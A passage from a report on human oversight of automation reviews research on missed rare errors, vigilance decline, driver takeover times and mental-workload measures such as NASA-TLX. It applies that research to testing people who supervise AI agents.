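| Fleck and Mitroff | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* | 42% | 60% (1 in 10) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

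The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, which complicates the comparison. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory. Together with the miss rates, this gives a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. A higher threshold may therefore explain only part of the difference in misses, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

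In laboratory experiments, a higher threshold for reporting a target seems to explain most of the effect. Among the 141 people, correct rejections rose from 98 to 99.6 per cent as targets became rare. Combined with the miss rates in the table, this gives a d' of about 2.3 for common targets and 2.4 for rare ones. Participants could tell targets from non-targets as well as before but were less ready to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. The threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity and no reliable difference between novices and professionals. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects.

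Few of these experiments used targets rarer than 1 per cent, but real errors often are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players screen airport luggage. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Detection depended on how rare each kind of item was, so a tester who gets the overall error rate right but plants every kind of error equally often may still overstate the catch rate for the rarest kind.

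Some people miss a target even though they have seen it. Fleck and Mitroff let ten of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer, and this cut misses of the rarest targets from 27 to 10 per cent. These participants had evidently noticed many of the targets just too late to avoid answering "absent". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is hard to establish with ten people, and even with corrections the miss rate was 4 per cent for common targets and 10 per cent for the rarest. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, and a key that reverses the last answer does little for somebody whose mind was wandering.

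### Automation that seldom fails

In complacency experiments, researchers vary the reliability of an automated system and count how many of its failures people catch. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants fly a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The automation's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for one group, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the other.

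After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was catching far fewer of the automation's failures. Overall it caught about a third of them, while the group with changing reliability caught about four-fifths. But when participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures whatever the reliability, so the effect depended on their having other work to do. If a developer tests the accounts clerk when her only task is watching the payment agent, the clerk may do much better than she would while also answering the phone.

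The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to look less often at whatever seldom fails, so a missed failure does not prove that they looked too rarely. The reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model skipped checks for a similar reason. This is a good reason not to blame the overseer, but the failures still go uncaught.

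Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, extend the argument to AI. They expect people to disengage further as AI systems become more reliable, and so to be least prepared when an error occurs. They infer this from older research, not from experiments with AI.

### Whether the limits are absolute, and whether they hold at work

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They point to evidence that attention works in pulses, several times a second, and that activity in the brain networks behind it fluctuates. They also argue that people must briefly break off to remind themselves of their goal. Elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people who take the stimulant modafinil can hold their attention for unusually long periods, but Sharpe and Tyndall argue that they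 manage their attention better and still lapse.

Even if this argument is sound, it establishes little about a particular oversight role. A person won't miss a warning that stays on the screen for ten minutes because of a gap in attention lasting a fraction of a second, and few roles need perfect attention. A developer needs to know how long attention stays good enough, and can learn this only by measuring it. Sharpe and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, calling the existence of hard limits an open empirical question and adding that the real limits are probably graded and dependent on context.

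Laboratory results may not carry over to work. Experimenters often encourage more false alarms than a real job would produce, because they need false alarms to calculate sensitivity. Experienced staff can also use their knowledge of the job to compensate for lapses. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their own participants answered in under three seconds on average. They also cite a 2003 study that found the prevalence of disease had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected it.

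In the study by Evans and colleagues, however, radiologists missed cancers in their normal work. Sharpe and colleagues also cite a review of occupational studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, health-care, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Among lifeguards, experience affected the decline but did not eliminate it. The decline therefore probably occurs in many real jobs, but a percentage from the clock test can't be used to predict how many errors a particular clerk will miss.

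### Conditions for a realistic test

A test session should last as long as the real shift, with the usual breaks and other duties, since a 20-minute trial would have missed most of what Mackworth found. The tester should also report the catch rate separately for the early and late parts of the shift, because an average can hide a decline.

Errors in the test should be as rare as in real use, which makes testing slow. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the clerk reviews 300 a day. She meets a fraud about once every three days, so testing her on 50 frauds would take 167 working days. Planting three a day shortens this to about 17 days but makes errors roughly ten times as common. Evans and colleagues accepted a milder version of this compromise. A catch rate measured this way is more likely to be too high than too low, so a role that fails the test would probably fail in use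 as well, while a pass is weaker evidence that the role would work.

Participants also shouldn't know when an error is coming. They can agree in advance to a test with planted errors, as the radiologists did, without learning which cases are planted. A training session full of faults on the morning of the test could also inflate the result. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets, and the effect lasted into the next stretch of rare ones.

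### Remedies and their measured effects

Besides Mackworth's half-hour break and telephone call, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of reactions. They do not quantify either benefit. The reasoning for rotating staff between watching and other work is similar, but Sharpe and colleagues still list rotation among the measures that researchers should test in realistic simulations.

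Feedback reduced the decrement in Mackworth's clock test, but when targets are rare, feedback after every case makes people even less willing to report one. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, it increased the shift in threshold by almost one standard deviation, probably because people are told after nearly every case that nothing was wrong and learn to expect that. Caruso and colleagues also describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated the number of misses made participants too ready to report cancer, though an employer could hardly mislead its staff in this way for long.

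Planted errors can help people catch other errors, and airport screening already uses planted images of weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 participants, planted targets raised the catch rate for the other targets from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, removing about a quarter of the misses, without a significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and participants got no better at finding the other letter. Planted payment frauds might therefore not help a clerk notice a duplicate invoice.

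The benefit also required many planted cases, which made up a quarter of everything the 32 participants saw and doubled the share of cases with a target from 20 to 40 per cent. At that rate, a clerk with 300 real payments a day would also have to review 100 planted ones. A second reviewer may be a better use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images, although Becker and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether double reading reduces the prevalence effect.

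A company can't easily use the same planted errors to measure attention and to improve it. Planted errors have to be common enough to change how often the overseer expects an error if they are to improve performance, but that change prevents them from measuring ordinary performance. A company that intends to plant errors permanently should therefore test the role with errors planted at the rate it will use after release.

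## How long people take to resume control from automation

An overseer who notices a failure still has to stop what they are doing, work out what is happening and correct it. Researchers have timed this most often in cars that drive themselves part of the time, because the driver has to resume control whenever the automation reaches its limits. Their results give typical response times and some idea of how much longer the slowest drivers take.

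### The takeover experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a typical experiment. In a driving simulator, 57 people did a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. The task was to press a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, the drivers heard three beeps and saw a message telling them to take over. A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, and they had to steer into the left lane, pass it and pull back in. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and easier or harder versions of the memory task.

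Takeover time is the time from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget is how long the driver has to resume control before the system can no longer handle the situation. Here it was seven seconds, so a driver who first steers after three seconds has four left to get around the crash. Researchers call this remaining time the takeover buffer.

In some experiments, the automation fails without a request to take over, for example by letting the car drift towards the next lane, and the researchers time the driver from the moment the failure becomes visible. The response time also depends heavily on what the driver is supposed to be doing beforehand. With partial automation (Level 2), the driver must watch the road throughout, while with conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may do something else but must respond to a request to take over.

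Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, therefore distinguish sufficient control, when the driver is physically able to steer and brake, from full control, when the driver also understands the situation. They suggest checks of the road and mirrors, and stable driving, as signs of full control. Takeover time normally covers only sufficient control, so it is shorter than the total time a driver needs, which includes correcting the problem.

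The experiment with the blue box also has a common limitation. Its drivers gave up control for a minute at most, which is far too short to show the fall in attention that Mackworth measured over two hours.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. At the extremes, drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown used about 20 seconds of it.

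Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance affects takeover time. In their baseline case, a driver using Level 3 automation is looking at a fixed screen when a warning sounds for a hazard no more than eight seconds away, and there is no other traffic to consider. The model predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this driver. The table gives the prediction when one circumstance changes.

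| Change from the baseline | Predicted mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is supposed to watch the road (Level 2) | 1.62 s |
| The alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The driver has to consider other road users | 2.58 s |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
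| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Comparisons within single studies show effects in the same direction, though of different sizes. Using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to resume control, more than twice the model's estimate, while a visual task without a handheld device added only 0.29 seconds. Putting the device down and moving the hands back to the wheel may therefore take longer than looking up. Drivers resumed control 1.41 seconds sooner when alerts included sound or vibration than when they were purely visual, although only a handful of studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70.

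Receiving any takeover request shortened response times by 0.58 seconds compared with a silent failure. In a simple average of all 520 results, however, drivers who received no request appear faster, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, probably because studies without a request mostly used Level 2 automation, in which drivers were already watching the road. Comparing response times from two different roles can mislead a developer in the same way.

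Practice had one of the largest effects. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many published averages include practised responses. Real drivers may get little practice. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo's test cars in California drove 1.45 million miles in 2019 and handed control to the safety driver 110 times, or once every 13,182 miles. At that rate, somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would take over about once a year. A tester should report each participant's first takeover separately, since it is probably closest to what happens in use.

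### Why people slow down when they have more time

In direct comparisons, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare sensibly checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the wheel.

In a 2013 experiment, drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to resume control when they had five seconds to do so, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. In a 2024 experiment, time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced average takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time available, though it does not keep rising indefinitely. Someone who takes three seconds when seven are available might manage in two if they had to. A time measured under pressure also does not predict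 how soon people will respond when they have a minute.

Some drivers use the extra time to continue another task. Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024), in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, had 24 people text on a phone in a simulator and gave them either 10 or 30 seconds to take over. The texts required them to read a news story, recall a personal fact or give directions. Some drivers stopped texting and drove, while others looked up at the road, went back to the phone and then took over. The choice depended on the time budget and, in a second experiment, on whether driving or texting had priority, but not on how demanding the texts were. This choice affected when drivers took over but not how well they drove afterwards.

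Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. Short takeover times are typical of emergencies, and several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a high workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering hard. Ch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which tasks like reading or typing had no effect on takeover time but made drivers worse at keeping to their lane.

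In the experiment with the blue box, drivers always had seven seconds to take over, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to hitting the crashed vehicles and felt less safe. Drivers did best when they had about five or six seconds left after their first input, which means they had responded within one or two seconds. They may have done well because they had more time left or because quick responders were also better drivers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving slower drivers longer to take over would be a better test of whether the remaining time matters.

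The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended with the takeover times in those studies. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, less than a third of the recommended budget, which left another six seconds. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers disagree on what a good takeover is. The review found 38 different measures of takeover quality. One of them, how close the car comes to a collision, gives better scores to drivers who brake hard, although hard braking may be uncomfortable for the people in the car.

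Very long budgets have drawbacks too, because a driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm. In the review's proposed curve, outcomes first improve as the budget gets longer and then slowly get worse, but the curve is a sketch that wasn't fitted to data. The best length also depends on the user, since older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

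### The slow responses that an average hides

In one experiment in the review, young drivers who were reading in light traffic took an average of 3.61 seconds (standard deviation 1.79) to resume control after a non-urgent request. A planner might conclude that seven seconds, almost twice the average, is plenty.

Takeover times don't follow a symmetrical bell curve, however. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take very long, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. If m is the mean takeover time and s its standard deviation, then

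σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

99th percentile = e^(μ + 2.326σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and 99 per cent of a standard bell curve lies below 2.326. For the young readers, μ is 1.174 and σ is 0.469, so the 99th percentile is e^2.265, or about 9.6 seconds. Half of such drivers would take over within 3.2 seconds, and one in twenty would need more than seven. The older drivers in the same experiment averaged 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84, which puts their 99th percentile at 10.3 seconds.

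These percentiles depend on the assumed shape of the tail, which small experiments can hardly check. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had about 20 participants. A random group of 20 has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of including nobody from the slowest 1 per cent. The very slowest cases may also have causes that the curve does not describe, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

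Drivers who know that the request isn't urgent have little reason to hurry, so 9.6 seconds may overstate what the slowest young readers would need in an emergency. Published means can err in the other direction, because researchers usually calculate them only from drivers who respond. If 20 people have seven seconds to take over, and 18 do so in three seconds on average while two never react, the published mean is three seconds, although one driver in ten would have crashed. A tester should report the share of people who miss the deadline alongside any average.

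### Simulator volunteers and professional test drivers

Drivers on real roads have sometimes responded much faster than those in simulators. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with California for September 2014 to November 2015. After system failures, Google's drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average and Mercedes-Benz's in 0.84, less than a third of the average in the meta-analysis. In a later set of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

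The road and simulator results aren't directly comparable, so the threefold gap doesn't show that simulators exaggerate takeover times by that much. The road drivers were company test drivers, whom Dixit and colleagues describe as trained and constantly alert. Their job was to watch the car and take control as often as they felt necessary, whereas most simulator volunteers had something else to do. The road drivers also had frequent reminders that the automation could fail. Mercedes-Benz reported 980 handovers to the driver per 1,000 miles, and Google reported 1.1 per 1,000 miles. Under the Californian rule, timing started when the car alerted the driver, so the result excludes the time needed to perceive the problem, as Dixit and colleagues note.

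Even among these drivers, response times lengthened as the cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The two companies' average times were nearly identical, but the standard deviation was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz. If the times were lognormally distributed, the slowest 1 per cent took more than 2.7 seconds at Google and more than 4.4 at Mercedes-Benz.

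Volunteers in a simulator cannot get hurt, so they may be in less of a hurry to take over. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Takeover times did not differ significantly between basic and more realistic simulators, but that comparison is weak evidence about how people respond to real danger. Simulator studies are probably more reliable for identifying which conditions slow people down than for measuring exactly how many seconds they take. Neither simulator nor real-car studies directly measure how quickly an ordinary owner would take over after six months of watching films in the same car.

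### Transition times in vehicle rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system can't continue, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving while it waits. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a controlled stop, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to take over, according to Liang and colleagues.

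The lognormal calculation implies that ten seconds would be too short for 0.8 per cent of the young drivers who were reading and 1.2 per cent of the older ones. When the ten seconds ran out, their car would slow down with its hazard lights flashing, whereas in most experiments they would hit something. The regulation therefore doesn't depend on every driver responding, which probably matters more for safety than whether drivers get eight seconds or twelve.

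For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system has to request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before reaching them. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at four metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this stop, it needs another 163 metres. So the request has to come more than half a kilometre before the exit, even though a typical driver would take over within about the first 150 metres.

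The driver does not always get ten seconds. After a severe failure the car may begin its stop immediately, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or swerve by itself. The regulation also relies on the system to detect every situation in which the driver must take over. A system may never issue a takeover request, as happened before a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

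The car must also check continuously that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and, after at most 15 seconds of warning, issues a takeover request. It also issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. The request automatically stops any film on the car's own screen but doesn't interrupt a phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices caused some of the longest delays in the experiments.

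Newer rules cover more kinds of automated vehicle. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Before one of these, UN Regulation No. 185, was adopted, negotiators amended its requirements for what happens when the system cannot continue, among other parts (GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, 2026). The regulation will apply in every country that belongs to the underlying agreement and has neither objected nor opted out, according to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the draft of a related global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements.

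Regulators have also debated how much to test the fallback response. In April 2026, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that manufacturers explain their choice of test scenarios and justify the number. It also removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could then test widely different situations with few people, which could reveal a badly designed request to take control but not how the slowest drivers respond.

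### Applying the findings to software agents

When an AI agent asks a person to intervene, the time budget runs from its request until the harm becomes unavoidable. What the agent does if nobody answers is the equivalent of the car's controlled stop. Suppose the invoice-paying agent asks the clerk about the changed account number ten minutes before the bank releases the payments. If the clerk answers after eleven minutes, she is too late if the agent left the payment in the batch, but the delay does almost no harm if the agent took the payment out until she answered.

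Stopping can be unsafe for an AI agent, as it can for a car on a motorway. An agent that pauses halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some customers with two records and others with none. The developer could have it move the records in small, reversible batches and ask for approval before each one. The UN regulation similarly requires a car approaching a motorway exit to ask the driver to take over while it still has room to stop. The agent could also check that its overseer is available before it starts, for example by requiring that they have replied to a message within the last few minutes.

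The comparison between driving and overseeing an AI agent is weaker for what the person has to do when they take over. A driver looks up at the road and resumes a skill they have practised for years, whereas an overseer may return to several hours of the agent's work and have to reconstruct what it changed and why, which takeover experiments do not measure.

Research on interrupted programmers suggests that people need minutes rather than seconds to resume control from automation. In 2011 Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber published an analysis of 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. Programmers interrupted while editing code resumed editing within a minute only about 10 per cent of the time. Before resuming, they often looked through other parts of the program to remind themselves what they had been doing. They were returning to their own work, so someone who has to understand an AI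 agent's work for the first time may well need longer. A developer can find out only by timing people on realistic cases.

The distinction between sufficient and full control is especially important for an AI agent. The tester has to stop the clock when the person has made the right correction. Suppose the database agent stops with an error at 05:30, and the company's website has to reopen at 06:00. The engineer on call opens the alert and clicks "take control" after two minutes. She then needs 20 minutes to find out which records the agent has moved, 5 to choose a remedy and 10 to restore the data. She finishes after 37 minutes, seven minutes late, but a test that stopped the clock at her first click would have recorded a takeover time of two minutes.

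The clerk may open the agent's message and then finish her phone call before starting work on the request, like the drivers who glanced at the road and went back to their phones. A log that records only when she opened the message would make her response look faster than it was. Unlike a driver with one car, she may also have several agents to oversee, in which case the time budget has to include the time a request waits in the queue as well as her response time.

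A developer can often lengthen the time budget by delaying the agent's action, whereas a car approaching a crash cannot delay the collision. But people may respond later when they have more time, so the safety margin may grow by less than the added delay. If the bank released the batch an hour after the request instead of ten minutes, the clerk might reasonably finish something else before reading the message. The developer would then have to test the role again with the new deadline, because responses to a ten-minute deadline are poor evidence of how people act when they have an hour.

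## Measuring mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. An overseer can meet every deadline in a test and still have no attention left for another problem. Workload differs from utilisation, which is the share of time a person is busy. A clerk who spends an hour approving identical payments is busy the whole time but may have plenty of attention to spare.

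Nobody can observe mental workload directly, and researchers don't agree on how to define it. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions. Testers ask people how hard the work was, give them a second task and see how much their performance on it suffers, or record bodily signals such as pupil size, heartbeat and brain activity.

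### Asking people to rate the work

The most widely used rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 per cent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, used it.

After a task, the person marks six lines, each divided into 20 equal intervals and scored from 0 to 100. The manual from NASA defines the six subscales:

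- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required;
- physical demand: how much physical activity it required;
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt;
- performance: how successful they think they were, from good (0) to poor (100);
- effort: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did;
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt, as opposed to content and relaxed.

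The person then sees the subscales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six subscales make 15 pairs. The number of times the person picks a subscale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and

overall workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Suppose that a programmer has spent an hour reviewing commands from several coding agents.

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
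|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,015 |

Her overall workload is 1,015/15, or about 68. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which would give her 55. Babaei and colleagues describe this plain average as the recommended version, because later research found that the scale works about as well without the weights. *AgentStepper* (2026), which tests a tool for debugging software agents, also leaves out physical demand, which would make her score 64. A tester therefore has to use the same version throughout and report which one.

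The performance subscale is easy to misread because it runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high. According to the manual, this has confused some people. If the programmer read it backwards and marked 60 instead of 40, her weighted score would rise to 72.

The separate ratings are often more useful than the total. In the *AgentStepper* experiment, people with the debugging tool reported lower workload on all three tasks than people without it, with the largest differences in perceived performance and frustration. If a developer's reviewers report high temporal demand, slowing the agents might help, whereas high frustration may point to a badly designed screen.

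A single score for a whole hour also doesn't show how high the workload was in the worst five minutes. With the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, the person presses one of five keys every few minutes, from under-used to overloaded, so the tester can compare the ratings with what was happening at the time. The Bedford scale uses a few yes-or-no questions to lead the person to one of ten ratings of spare capacity. But any question during the task interrupts the person. An alternative in NASA's manual is to replay a recording afterwards and stop it after each segment for a rating. In two simulations, ratings from a replay correlated highly with ratings given at the time.

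### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

A second task can reveal a shortage of capacity before performance on the main task drops. Suppose the programmer has to press a pedal whenever a small light comes on. With nothing else to do, she takes 0.35 seconds on average. With four agents to oversee, she takes 0.5 seconds, and with eight, she takes 0.9 seconds and misses one light in five. She might review commands equally well with four agents or eight, but eight leave her less capacity for anything unexpected.

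*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) points out that reaction times have a true zero, so 0.8 seconds is twice as long as 0.4. By contrast, Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

The method works only if the person gives the main task priority. The tester should ask the person to do this, then check that they did by comparing the catch rate with and without the light. If the catch rate falls when the light is added, the second task has changed how the person does the main one.

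The two tasks also have to compete for the same capacity. According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, which is why a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. A programmer who reads code all day might respond quickly to a beep even when she couldn't take in another line. A second task that belongs to the job may work better. A tester could send the accounts clerk written questions from a colleague and time her replies.

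Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, gave 60 people a reaction-time task alongside up to two other tasks while recording brain activity and asking for ratings. Their best model's predictions of how often people failed to respond had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual number of lapses, and the most useful inputs were the average reaction time and its variability. Because the reaction times and the lapses came from the same task, the result is weak evidence that slow reactions to a light predict missed errors in an agent's work.

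### Pupils, heartbeats and brain waves

Pupils widen when people think hard, usually by less than half a millimetre. Changes in light can change pupil size by several millimetres, so switching from a dark window to a bright one on a screen can hide the effect. Pupil size is therefore most useful in a laboratory with constant lighting and screens of equal brightness.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it often falls when people concentrate. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give about 54 milliseconds, while intervals of 800, 810, 805 and 812 give about 8. The expected fall is not dependable. Movement, stress and many other things also affect the heart, and Matthews and colleagues report that in some simulator studies harder tasks raised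 heart-rate variability.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, theta waves (4 to 7 cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head and alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) to weaken further back. Researchers often divide theta strength by alpha strength, and a higher ratio suggests a higher workload.

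*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) tested this ratio on 34 people identifying objects in blurred images. Algorithms sorted each person's recordings into low and high workload without information about which images were hard. The groups matched the easy and hard images 72 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This comparison left out the images of medium difficulty, which the ratio did not separate clearly from the others. Some mismatches may reflect real differences in workload, since a person can struggle with an image that most people find easy.

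An accuracy of 79 per cent would be too low for a live overload alarm. Suppose an overseer is overloaded in 5 of every 100 periods, and the device correctly classifies 79 per cent of both overloaded and normal periods. It would detect about four of the five overloaded periods but also raise about 20 false alarms, so only one alarm in six would be right. The experiment also required people to sit as still as possible and decide within six seconds, and it could not use text, which most people who oversee AI agents spend much of their time reading.

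### Whether any score marks overload

Researchers call the workload at which performance starts to break down the "red line". The best-known proposal for where it lies uses the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, in which people rate their time pressure, mental effort and stress, and these ratings are converted to a score from 0 to 100. In 1988 Reid and Colle put the red line at 40, plus or minus 10, based mainly on laboratory tasks. Researchers later found a red line within this range in an air-to-ground combat task.

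The agreement between such different tasks is some evidence for a common limit, but a range from 30 to 50 is wide. The researchers also needed an objective standard of performance to find the red line in the combat task, and a developer would have to measure performance in a new role before knowing whether 40 applied to it. Predicting when people will cross the line is even harder. Neural networks built on data from eight people predicted a red-line workload with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy on their training data, but only 70 to 75 per cent on new data.

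NASA-TLX has no accepted red line. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another in which scores ranged from about 6 to 88. The programmer's score of 68 therefore suggests her hour was harder than most published tasks, but the average of past experiments is not a safety limit. *In search of the redline* calls the limits of both overload and underload "elusive".

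A developer can find the limit for one role by raising the load in steps until the catch rate falls. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors with four, six or eight agents but only 60 per cent with ten, the limit lies between eight and ten. If their ratings of mental workload also jump at ten agents, the developer can later treat similar ratings as a reason to check the catch rate again. These ratings would work as a warning only for that job and screen, and perhaps only for people with similar experience.

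### When a low workload is a warning

People can also perform badly because they have too little to do. *In search of the redline* describes a theory that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. Suppose an overseer has 100 units of capacity when busy but only 60 during a quiet hour. A sudden failure that requires 80 units would exceed her capacity in the quiet hour, although she could have handled it when busy if it replaced her other work. The paper also suggests that this theory, and perhaps underload in general, may apply only to work with automation, which is the kind of work an overseer does.

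Low scores are also ambiguous. In two samples that Babaei and colleagues mention, people who did nothing but wait had average NASA-TLX scores of 12.0 and 14.8. An overseer who approves everything without reading it might score only slightly higher, and so might an expert with an easy job. High scores don't rule out underload either, because many people find a long, uneventful watch tiring and stressful. A tester can tell these cases apart by planting a serious failure after a quiet period and seeing whether the person notices and corrects it.

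### Why the measures disagree

Results from different methods of measuring workload often don't rise and fall together, which suggests that the methods don't all measure the same thing. Matthews and colleagues describe research in which workload ratings and readings from five bodily sensors were largely independent of one another. In four simulator studies, harder tasks always raised the ratings and changed at least one bodily signal, but which signals changed depended on the job.

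Workload ratings also predict performance poorly. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, from groups of 101 to 342 people. People with higher workload scores performed significantly worse in only four of them. The strongest correlation, −0.35, accounts for 12 per cent of the variation in performance. In two tests of simulated driving, the correlations were practically zero.

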